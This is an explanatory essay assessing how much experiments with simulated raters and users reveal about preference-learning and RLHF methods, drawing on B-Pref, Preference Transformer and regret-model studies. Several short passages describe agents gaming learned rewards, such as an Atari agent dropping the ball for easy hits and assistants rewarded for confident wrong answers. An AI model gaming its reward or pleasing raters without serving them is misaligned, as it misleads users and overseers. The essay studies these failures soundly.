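# How much tests on synthetic humans show about preference learning methods

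## What synthetic humans are and what a test on them could establish

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their choices, ratings, edits or behaviour, and then train a system on the result. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT. To show that a new method works, many researchers still test it on synthetic humans rather than on real people. Synthetic humans are programs that stand in for people. Some are a few lines of code with a fixed rule for choosing, and others are language models told to act as a rater or a user. For example, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which presents a way of choosing the most informative questions to put to a rater, uses only labels from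 a program in its main experiments. How much such a test shows about real people depends on the kind of program and on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw.

### Learning from comparisons

People often recognise what they want more easily than they can specify it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for that based on the robot's sensor readings, and a rough rule can lead to behaviour that scores well without giving the person what they wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead showed a person two clips of simulated behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better.

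With language models, people compare written answers instead of clips. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a comparison from PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbots. The question is whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and recommends checking a recent source. The person prefers the longer answer, and the question, the winning answer and the losing answer become one entry in the dataset.

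Developers use many such entries to fit a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They train it to give the winner in each entry a higher number than the loser. The assistant then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because a reward model scores some answers too highly and optimisation tends to steer the assistant towards them.

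Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Each option has a hidden score r, and the chance that a person picks A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

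Suppose, with β set to 1, that 100 people judge the two answers about South Africa and 73 pick the longer one. The best-fitting scores are any two numbers about 1 apart, since a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance. Scores of 1 and 2 fit as well as 101 and 102. Comparisons can therefore determine only differences in reward, not its absolute level, as Lambert (2025) also notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each comparison, the fitting procedure assigns the reward model a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.69 if the model scores the two answers equally, 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 lower.

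The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the chooser picks the higher-scoring option. At β = 0, every choice is a coin flip. When the two scores differ by 1, the chooser picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and over 99% at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the chooser stops making mistakes. Between these extremes, mistakes are most common when the scores are close. At β = 2, the chooser has only a 55% chance of picking the better option when the scores differ by 0.1, but a 99.8% chance when they differ by 3. Real raters can also make mistakes on easy pairs, such as pressing the wrong key when tired, so Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance of a random answer.

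Doubling every score and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a chooser is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. The reward-model formulas in Lambert and in Liu and colleagues leave β out, so the scores absorb its effect. Someone who programs a simulated chooser, however, must pick a value for β.

### Why researchers use stand-ins

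The most obvious reason to use synthetic humans is money. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one preference label from a human costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues paid only $6 per thousand labels from language models. Synthetic humans also save time. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. A program replies at once, and the time saved adds up when a researcher wants to try dozens of variants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that human feedback requires a well-designed interface, arrives with a delay and varies in quality, and suggests that these difficulties may explain why so many studies evaluate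 new algorithms on simulated feedback.

Simulated feedback is also repeatable, since another laboratory can run the same program but cannot rehire the same people in the same mood. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) gives reproducibility as a reason for simulating its human raters. Simulation is also safer for conversational systems, because an undertrained assistant cannot harm a simulated user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) mention this advantage alongside cost and scale in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*.

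Above all, an experimenter can know exactly what a simulated person is meant to prefer. The experimenter writes a ground-truth reward, the rule the simulated person uses to score behavior, and hides it from the learner. After training, the experimenter measures how much of that reward the trained system collects. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning in simulated robots, say that a standard test with human raters is difficult because nobody has access to a human's reward function. Christiano and colleagues measured the reward in tasks where they knew it, but could only judge the other tasks by watching videos of the results. They remark that their method would be of practical use in tasks of this second kind, where exact scoring isn't possible.

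A real person may not have a reward function to discover. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and cultural context, and on which two reasonable raters may disagree. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that human feedback varies with the person and the setting and changes during an interaction, and that researchers keep to simpler models mainly because these make learning tractable. Researchers who use simulated humans often acknowledge that real feedback is more complicated. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) says that simulated feedback makes large-scale evaluation possible but misses the systematic biases of human feedback, and adds a study with eight human participants.

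### Three kinds of stand-in

A scripted teacher compares two behaviours using the ground-truth reward and labels the first as better, the second as better, or the two as equal, or gives no answer. The simplest version always picks the behaviour with the higher total reward. Lee and colleagues add β and several settings for human-like faults. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses a very simple setup. Each option is a list of 20 random numbers, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them, with the weights also drawn at random. A noisy chooser with those weights stands in for the human. A second, biased teacher uses the same weights plus a shift in a random direction, with the size of the shift set by μ. As μ rises, more of this teacher's labels contradict the true preferences. The experimenter knows everything in this setup exactly, but none of it came from a person. Lindner and El-Assady made a similar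 criticism of B-Pref, whose simulated faults are based neither on human data nor on research on cognitive biases.

A simulated annotator is a language model that does the job of a paid rater. It takes an instruction and two answers, usually with guidelines for judging, and outputs a preference. Its judgements have some connection to people, because the model learned from human writing, but nobody wrote the rule by which it chooses, and nobody can extract that rule from the model. Without a known rule to check results against, researchers use win rates, meaning how often the annotator prefers a system's answers to those of a fixed rival. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from language models have low noise and high bias. If that is right, collecting more simulated labels will not fix their main defect, because averaging reduces noise but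 not bias.

Some synthetic humans fall between a scripted teacher and a simulated annotator. In *DxHF* (2025), a study of an interface for comparing long texts, a language model scores the two texts and a formula with an adjustable β turns those scores into a choice. Researchers can also add a description of a particular person to the model's input, which is called persona conditioning. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model each participant's demographics, their own account of their values, and a statement of how they wanted an AI to behave.

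A simulated user plays the human side of a conversation or task. Given a goal and the conversation so far, it writes the next message. Suh and colleagues took the goals from real conversations (getting a text rewritten more concisely, for example) and hid them from the assistant, which saw only the messages. Each conversation ran until the simulator ended it or had taken five turns. Some of their simulated users were role-playing simulators, which are general assistant models prompted to behave like a user. Another was a fine-tuned simulator, which the team had trained on real users' messages.

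An annotator judges existing answers, while a simulated user also determines what the assistant must respond to next. If the simulated user always explains itself clearly, the assistant gets no practice with people who don't. A simulated user also need not express a preference. Suh and colleagues left the scoring to separate judge models, which could see the hidden goal. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares such outside judging with a reward based on the simulator's own assessment of the assistant at each turn. Kirk and colleagues had simulated users talk with four assistants and then rank them, so one program served as both user and annotator.

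### What a simulated result could support

A reader might draw several conclusions when a new method does well on synthetic humans. The table lists each conclusion with the evidence it would need, and also includes the separate claim that a method can fail.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The algorithm works under its own assumptions | The simulation alone |
| It ranks above its rivals | The same methods run on people as well, and a comparison of the two orders |
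| Its gain has a certain size | The gain as measured on people, or a correction fitted to human data |
| It predicts individuals | The choices of particular people beside simulations of those same people |
| A system trained this way serves real people | Real people using the trained system |
| A failure is possible | One simulated case, and a reason to think that some people resemble it |

Simulation can settle whether an algorithm works under its own assumptions. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which presents a method for stating a person's inferred preferences in plain language, includes such a test on moral dilemmas and films. Each of 50 synthetic participants had a hidden list of preference weights and chose by the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 2. The researchers then fitted the same formula to the choices. Success in such a test is good evidence that the code is sound and that a given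 number of comparisons is enough, but not that people choose by the formula, because the simulation assumes they do. The researchers ran the simulation to complement experiments on human subjects.

Dubois and colleagues say they wanted to find out which algorithms and settings work best on simulated data, and to apply that lesson to training on human data. They were not trying to train a good model on the simulated data itself. A simulator can be wrong about a lot and still be useful for this. If it overstates every method's performance by the same amount, for example, the ranking doesn't change. The number of methods compared matters, though, because a simulator with no information about people would rank two methods correctly half the time, and four methods one time in 24. How far a simulated win should change anyone's opinion depends on its Bayes factor, which is how much more probable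 the win is if the method really is better than if it is not.

It also matters how someone uses the ranking. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways social scientists replace survey respondents with language models. Some simulate first to decide which studies are worth running on people. Others check the simulation against people in one setting, then use it in place of people in a related one. If the ranking is wrong, the first group wastes a study, while the second may publish the wrong ranking as a finding.

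A simulation can rank methods correctly and still misjudge how much they differ. Suppose three methods win 70%, 60% and 55% of comparisons in simulation, but 54%, 52% and 51% with people. The ranking is the same, but a company that paid for the first method because of its 10-point lead in simulation would get a lead of only 2 points with people. Hullman and colleagues describe a remedy, statistical calibration, which uses a sample of human answers to correct a larger sample of simulated ones. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes such a method for group averages, and warns that the method does not validate the simulation of individual behaviour.

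A simulator can predict the average preference correctly and still misjudge many individuals. If 60 people in 100 like short answers and 40 like long ones, a simulator that picks the short answer for everybody will identify the more popular method but misjudge 40 people. That may be tolerable for most products, but not for a method meant to adapt to each user. Testing how well a simulator matches individuals also requires measuring how consistent each person is. Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ratings with the same participant's ranking in the same trial, and took that self-consistency as the ceiling for any simulation.

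A simulator needs to be more reliable for training than for measurement. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including habits that appeal only to the simulator, so a simulator that judges ordinary answers well may misjudge the answers that training produces. Suh and colleagues therefore propose grading a user simulator by how well an assistant trained on it performs with real people. Even then, the assistant can please people without serving them well, because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, a human rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

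One simulated person is enough to show that a method can fail, and that person need not be typical. Lee and colleagues designed their simulated teachers to look for such failures, giving each a single fault so that a drop in performance can be traced to it. The result matters in practice only if some real people share the fault, and estimating how often the method would fail requires data on how many do.

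## Scripted teachers with built-in biases

Researchers who trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from preferences long relied on scripted teachers that never make mistakes. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave the teacher adjustable faults, which many later studies have copied. Several teams have also run the same learning methods on labels from people, so we can compare the two sets of results.

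### How the B-Pref teacher chooses a label

Lee and colleagues call their program SimTeacher. It takes two clips of a robot's behaviour, each 25 or 50 time steps long, and adds up the true reward in each. It then goes through four steps:

1. If even the better clip earned less than a skip threshold, the teacher gives no label and the learner discards the pair. A person might do the same on seeing nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
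2. If the two totals differ by less than an equal threshold, the teacher labels the clips as equally good.
3. Otherwise it draws a winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula with a chosen β. At this step it can also discount the earlier part of each clip. With a discount of γ, a reward that came k steps before the end counts only γ^k as much as one at the very end.
4. With probability ε, it swaps the winner and the loser.

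Suppose both thresholds are 2 points, β is 1, γ is 1 and ε is 0.1, and the clips earned 12 and 9 points. The better clip's score exceeds the skip threshold, and the 3-point gap exceeds the equal threshold. The teacher picks the 12-point clip 95% of the time in step 3. After the random swaps in step 4, that clip gets the winning label 86% of the time.

Reward scales differ between tasks, so a threshold of 2 points could be strict in one task and trivial in another. Lee and colleagues therefore tie the thresholds to the robot's progress. Each threshold is a tenth of the total reward the robot currently earns, on average, over the length of a clip. As the robot improves, the teacher ignores behaviour that it would have labelled earlier. The effect of β also depends on the reward scale, but Lee and colleagues set it to 1 in every task. As a result, the teacher makes almost no mistakes when rewards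 are large but many when they are small.

B-Pref has six standard teachers. Five of them differ from the faultless one in a single setting.

| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds zero | Always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs mostly when the totals are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one label in ten, however easy the pair |
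| Skip | Skip threshold above zero | Gives no label when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Equal threshold above zero | Labels near ties as equal |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of the clip |

The Myopic teacher gives much more weight to the later steps of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, and the first step counts less than 1% as much as the last.

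### Two learning methods on the six teachers

Lee and colleagues tried these teachers on a two-legged and a four-legged walking robot, and on a robot arm that had to press a button or sweep an object into place. They compared two learning methods. PrefPPO, their update of Christiano and colleagues' method, uses a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm. PEBBLE, which three of the four authors had developed earlier, starts with a period of exploration without labels, so that the teacher has varied behaviour to judge. It also recalculates the reward of all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. For a fair comparison, the team gave PrefPPO the exploration period too.

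PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, with its largest lead on the robot arm. Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never name the wrong winner, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues adjusted PEBBLE to allow for random answers, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, but this helped only marginally.

On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were better teachers than Oracle. This is probably because Oracle picks a winner even when two clips differ trivially, so the reward model is trained to fit a difference that hardly matters. If so, giving real raters a button for ties would be worthwhile.

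B-Pref also showed how much a ranking of methods can depend on the task, even when all the labels are synthetic. On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE learned most from labels on pairs where its reward models were uncertain or disagreed. Christiano and colleagues had used a similar rule for choosing pairs, and in their own tests on synthetic labels it did worse than random choice in some tasks.

### Human labels in games and simulated robots

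Christiano and colleagues had already compared human and synthetic labels in 2017. In eight simulated robotics tasks, they trained on 700 human comparisons, and separately on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a faultless program. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. In seven Atari games, they used 5,500 human labels. The results were mostly similar to those from 5,500 synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as good as those from 40% fewer, which is 3,300. (The paper's description of the Atari runs lists 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, apparently carried over from the robotics experiments. Its discussion of the results mentions 3,300.)

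Three tasks were exceptions to this pattern. People were clearly better teachers than the program for Ant, a four-legged robot, because they were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. People also did better in the driving game Enduro, where a beginner almost never overtakes another car by chance. The human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, whereas the program rewarded only points. In Qbert, however, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two are hard to judge in that game.

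The close match elsewhere is partly due to how the researchers set up the tasks. The original robotics rewards penalized large forces in the joints, which raters cannot see in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty. They also gave the contractors written rules. For the one-legged Hopper, for example, the first priority was movement to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. The people were applying a rule much like the program's. Each human result also comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of three or five, so small differences between them mean little. Only one method learned from human labels, so the experiment compares the two sources of labels but cannot show whether different methods would rank the same with both.

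A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), found larger gaps between human and synthetic labels. Its agents learned from recordings of an expert player as well as preference labels, in nine games with up to 6,800 labels per run. Human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They did about as well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

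Ibarz and colleagues considered two explanations, that the raters might have made mistakes or that they might have rewarded something other than the game's score. The team estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. They then had the synthetic teacher reverse labels at various rates, and found that errors at this level did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the main problem was what the raters rewarded. They prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

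These raters presumably wanted the agent to win, and they rewarded what looked like steps towards winning, as the Enduro raters had done with better results. A person can add a consideration that the true reward never contained, but none of the B-Pref teachers does this. All six start from the true reward and then lose or distort some of it.

### Preference Transformer on scripted and human labels

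In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained three reward models on both kinds of label, so their results can show whether the models rank the same way on each. The simplest model scores each moment of a clip separately and adds up the scores. The second has a memory, so its score for a moment can depend on what happened before. Their own model, Preference Transformer, also learns how much weight to give each moment.

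They trained all three on twelve datasets of recorded behaviour. Four came from AntMaze, in which the Ant robot navigates a maze. Four came from locomotion tasks with a hopping and a walking robot, and four from tasks in which a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can. The scripted teacher made no mistakes, like Oracle. The table gives average scores over eight runs. For AntMaze and locomotion, 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. The robot-arm scores are success rates in per cent.

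| Tasks | Labels | Simple model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Both baselines did worse on human labels than on scripted ones in all three groups. In one of the hopping datasets, the simple model's score fell from 63 to 12. Preference Transformer's scores fell little or even rose. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests on scripted teachers can be misleading.

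The models' ranking changed less between scripted and human labels than that suggests. The same model wins on both kinds of label in eight of the nine pairwise comparisons (three pairs of models in each of three groups of tasks). The exception is in locomotion, where the model with memory beats Preference Transformer on scripted labels but loses to it on human ones. That reversal comes from a single hopping dataset, on which the standard deviations across runs were around 30 points. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer also leads on scripted labels, by 94 to 85.

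The size of the differences carried over much less well. In AntMaze, Preference Transformer led the model with memory by 11 points on scripted labels and by 25 on human ones. Someone who saw only the scripted results would have picked the right model but underestimated its lead by more than half.

Kim and colleagues also compared the labels pair by pair, and describe the disagreement between the human and scripted teachers as quite high in every task. In one AntMaze pair, the scripted teacher picked the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, although it had flipped onto its back. The human teacher picked the other clip. (Earlier work had found similar disagreement in simple grid worlds, and had proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.)

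The human teachers in this study were the authors. They did the labelling because they know robotics well and expected noisier labels from crowdworkers, and they left tests with crowdworkers to future work. But they had also designed the model to account for context and critical events, and their labelling instructions said to mark down a robot that had fallen or flipped even if it had got further. Their disagreement with the scripted teacher therefore comes partly from the difference between its coded rule and those instructions. Strangers without the instructions might have differed from the scripted teacher less often, or in other ways.

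An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found a drop in the opposite direction, from human labels to scripted ones. Their method, DPPO, skips the reward model and trains the robot's behaviour directly on the preferences. They compared it with two systems that use Preference Transformer as the reward model, one with the reinforcement-learning algorithm IQL and the other with CQL. On human labels for locomotion, DPPO averaged 78.8, the IQL system 67.8 and the CQL system 62.2. On scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL system did about as well as on human labels, while the CQL system did much worse. The CQL system was already last on human labels, so the order did not change, but the scripted test exaggerated its weakness. The IQL and CQL systems share a reward model, so the effect of switching labels evidently depends on the rest of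 the training as well. Here too, the human labels came from researchers. An and colleagues reused those of Kim and colleagues where they could and made the others themselves.

An and colleagues left out AntMaze because they found a bug in it. The recorded behaviour comes from robots with randomly placed goals, but the test always uses the same goal. When they corrected this, IQL's score on one medium-sized maze fell from 62 to 1.5. The bug affected scripted and human labels alike in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so it does not explain the gap between them, but it makes it hard to say what skill the AntMaze scores measure.

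### Whether invented faults are still useful

Lindner and El-Assady call B-Pref a promising step, but object that the faults it gives its teachers are invented. The Myopic teacher is a good example, since it gives extra weight only to the end of a clip. Kim and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to argue that people are especially sensitive to remarkable moments, which can come anywhere in a clip. The B-Pref teachers also keep the same β, γ and ε throughout a run, whereas a human rater may learn or lose interest.

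Lee and colleagues concede that no single teacher may match real people exactly, but point out that other researchers can easily combine the faults. Another defense of B-Pref is that a method that copes with many different errors is a safer choice than one that copes with none, even if nobody makes exactly those errors. The Mistake teacher's 10% error rate is also fairly realistic, since it is at the top of the range that Ibarz and colleagues observed in their human raters.

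I find this defence convincing for slips but not for differences in what people reward. Random slips cancel out. If the Mistake teacher labelled the same pair three times with independent errors, the majority label would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. The rater who punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge would presumably have given the same answer all three times. Robustness to the Mistake teacher is therefore weak evidence of robustness to that rater.

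It may even have drawbacks. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built *RIME* around the Mistake teacher because it had proved especially harmful in B-Pref. RIME sets aside labels to which the current reward model gives a very low probability, and reverses the most improbable ones. If the largest loss on a trusted label at the last update was 0.1, for example, the basic cut-off is a probability of just under 10%, with some extra tolerance early in training. This makes sense when wrong labels are rare and random. But a rater who cares about something the model has not yet learned will also produce improbable labels, and RIME could throw these away or reverse them. Cheng and colleagues do report that RIME suits non-expert raters better than earlier methods.

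### Crowdsourced labels

There is still little evidence on whether a ranking of robust methods from scripted tests holds for crowdworkers, because much of the recent work on varied or unreliable raters also simulates them. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a method for estimating each trainer's reliability on simulated feedback. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users who give different weights to three features of a robot's behaviour. To make these users more like real people, it adds B-Pref's noise, which changes 16% of the labels in one condition and 28% in another. Both figures are well above the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues observed. The added noise makes the test harder, but it makes it more realistic only if people judge these robots much less reliably than they judge Atari games.

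*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* adds a test on crowdsourced labels to its main experiments with a faultless teacher. The paper suggests that such labels may mix several distinct patterns of preference, which its algorithms may have trouble capturing because they were designed for a single rater. Adding random errors to one simulated rater would not reproduce this problem, since that rater would still have a single set of preferences. *PrefMoE* (2026) addresses the problem with a reward model made up of several specialised parts for raters who differ.

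*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the clearest recent numbers, though its human labels came from only a handful of people. It reports results for one method, VOTP, trained on scripted and human labels for seven datasets. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. On the four robot-arm tasks, where the human labels came from four people without a robotics background, the averages were almost identical, at 67.6 and 67.2. (Two of the four tasks have exactly the same scripted score and spread, which may be a copying error.) Most of the loss was in the two walking datasets, which used human labels from Kim and colleagues, given by experts with instructions to penalise an abnormal walk. The largest drop, on one of these datasets, was from 108 to 91. Because VOTP was the only method in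 this comparison, the results do not show whether a ranking of methods would stay the same with human labels.

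## When the simulated person and the learner share the same assumptions

A preference learner uses a formula for how people choose, and a scripted teacher uses one to produce its labels. Researchers often use the same formula for both, usually Bradley-Terry applied to the total reward in each clip. Such a test can't show whether people actually choose according to the formula, because the experimenter built it into the teacher.

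### What a matched test can show

Matched tests are still worth running, because methods can fail them. A method that cannot recover a reward from labels that fit its assumptions exactly is unlikely to do better with real ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes such a failure. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, labels on clips of equal length cannot show whether the reward for every step is too high or too low by the same amount. That amount can completely change the best behaviour. An agent that loses 1 point per step should reach its goal quickly, while one that gains 1 point per step should never reach it. The researchers addressed this by including clips in which the task ends early and setting the reward after the end to zero.

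A matched test can also make a method look better than it is, because the simulated errors may contain information that human errors lack. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. In both cases, a faultless teacher prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, so the learner cannot tell from its labels whether to gamble. A teacher whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model makes slightly fewer mistakes when the prize is larger, so with enough labels the learner can work out the prize from the error rate.

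Knox and colleagues tested this on small maps with gambles. In ten maps where a gamble could win 100 or lose 1,000, the learner failed every time with error-free labels and succeeded every time with labels containing Bradley-Terry errors. In ten others, where a gamble could win 1,000 or lose 50, it failed with both kinds of labels. Human errors may instead come from tiredness or a confusing screen, and a learner that treats them as a measure of how strongly people prefer one option to another will get the wrong answer.

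### Partial return and regret

The usual formula considers only the partial return of a clip, which is the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond instead to regret, the shortfall from the best available behaviour. In a task without chance events, it is

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V is the highest total reward that the agent can still collect from a given position. The probability of picking A over B then follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with β set to 1 and with regret(B) − regret(A) in place of the gap between the scores.

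Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step and the task ends when it reaches the goal. Two clips both start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In one, the agent moves two steps closer, and in the other, it steps away and then back.

| | Two steps closer | Away and back |
|---|---|---|
| V at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V at the end | −3 | −5 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |

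The partial returns are equal, so the usual formula predicts a 50-50 split, while the regret formula predicts that 88% of people will pick the clip in which the agent gets closer. The B-Pref teachers all score a clip by the rewards inside it, so their scores would not favor either one.

The formulas also treat luck differently. Partial return gives a high score to a clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. Regret, in its general form for tasks with chance events, counts the purchase as a mistake whether or not the ticket wins.

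Knox and colleagues compared two learners, one using the regret formula and the other the partial-return formula, on 100 randomly generated maps. They first gave each learner labels produced by its own formula. With 30 labels, the regret learner came close to the best possible behaviour on 83 maps and the partial-return learner on 73. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91. These results suggest that rewards would be easier to learn from people who chose by regret, but they are not evidence that people choose that way.

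The researchers then trained each learner on labels from the other's formula as well. With each teacher, the learner that used the same formula as the teacher did better. A test with only one of these teachers would have shown a clear winner, but the choice of teacher would have determined which. The partial-return learner did better on regret labels than the regret learner did on partial-return labels, so the regret learner may be more sensitive to a mismatch.

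### Which formula people follow

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, or 2 on brick, while reaching the destination added 50 and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. The instructions expressed these points as money. After some practice, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The team dropped 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

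Because the researchers had taught everyone the reward, they could calculate what each formula predicted for each pair. The average loss per choice was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. The regret formula therefore predicted people's choices better, though it gave those choices a typical probability of only about 56%, against 54% for partial return. Some of the remaining loss presumably comes from inconsistency that no formula could predict. The researchers also picked many of the pairs because the formulas disagreed on them, which makes the formulas easier to tell apart but the pairs less typical.

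A third formula, with a separate weight for each part of regret, did better than both, with a loss of 0.55. Its weights show that people took the starting position into account about half as much as the regret formula assumes. Neither original formula exactly describes these 50 people.

The regret learner also did better when trained on the human labels, but mainly when there were few of them. With 18 to 90 labels, it came close to the best behaviour more often than the other learner, while both always came close with about 180 or more.

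The partial-return learner needed extra data to reach this result. On the first batch of 1,437 human labels it scored −12.7, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible, while the regret learner scored 0.999. Knox and colleagues studied the learner's results on synthetic labels to find the cause, then collected a second batch of human labels that included clips with early endings. Without those clips, the score was still −12.7. The matched simulation was useful for diagnosing this fault, though it could not show which formula people follow.

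### Changing people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, kept the formulas and tried to bring people's choices closer to them by changing how people gave their preferences. The table shows whether those choices moved significantly closer to each formula than a control group's did.

| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return | Closer to regret |
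|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one task, then testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes | No |

The groups saw slightly different questions. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In another experiment, which involved chance events, a question meant to move people towards a third formula instead moved them significantly towards the regret formula.

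These groups are small, but the results suggest that how well a simulated chooser matches real people depends partly on the interface. A simulated chooser that imitates people well when they are asked one question may do worse when they are asked another. Researchers who check a simulation against people should therefore use the wording and training that their real raters will get.

A closer match does not guarantee a better result either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate partial return. These people followed the formula more closely in the same task, but the partial-return learner did worse with their labels than with the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the formula's failure to identify the reward. If they are right, making people behave more like the simulation can reproduce the simulation's defects.

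### Simulated people with known biases

Other studies deliberately give simulated people biases. Most are in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations rather than comparisons. The demonstrator in these studies often behaves differently than the learner assumes, which lets researchers measure how much a wrong assumption harms the results.

An early example is *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman. They programmed agents with false beliefs or with hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to abandon earlier plans for nearby rewards. A learner that allowed for these faults could infer what the agents wanted. Real people took part only as observers, who saw the same choices as the learner and judged what the chooser preferred. They too explained some choices as mistakes. This supports the method as an account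 of how people interpret others' choices, but it is weaker evidence about how people choose.

A learner that assumes one bias can infer the wrong preferences from a person who has a different one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

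Shah and colleagues tried to learn a demonstrator's bias from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator plans, then searched for the reward that would make the network behave as the demonstrator had. The demonstrators were all programs moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The study tested no real people, so it shows that the approach is hard even with simple, consistent biases.

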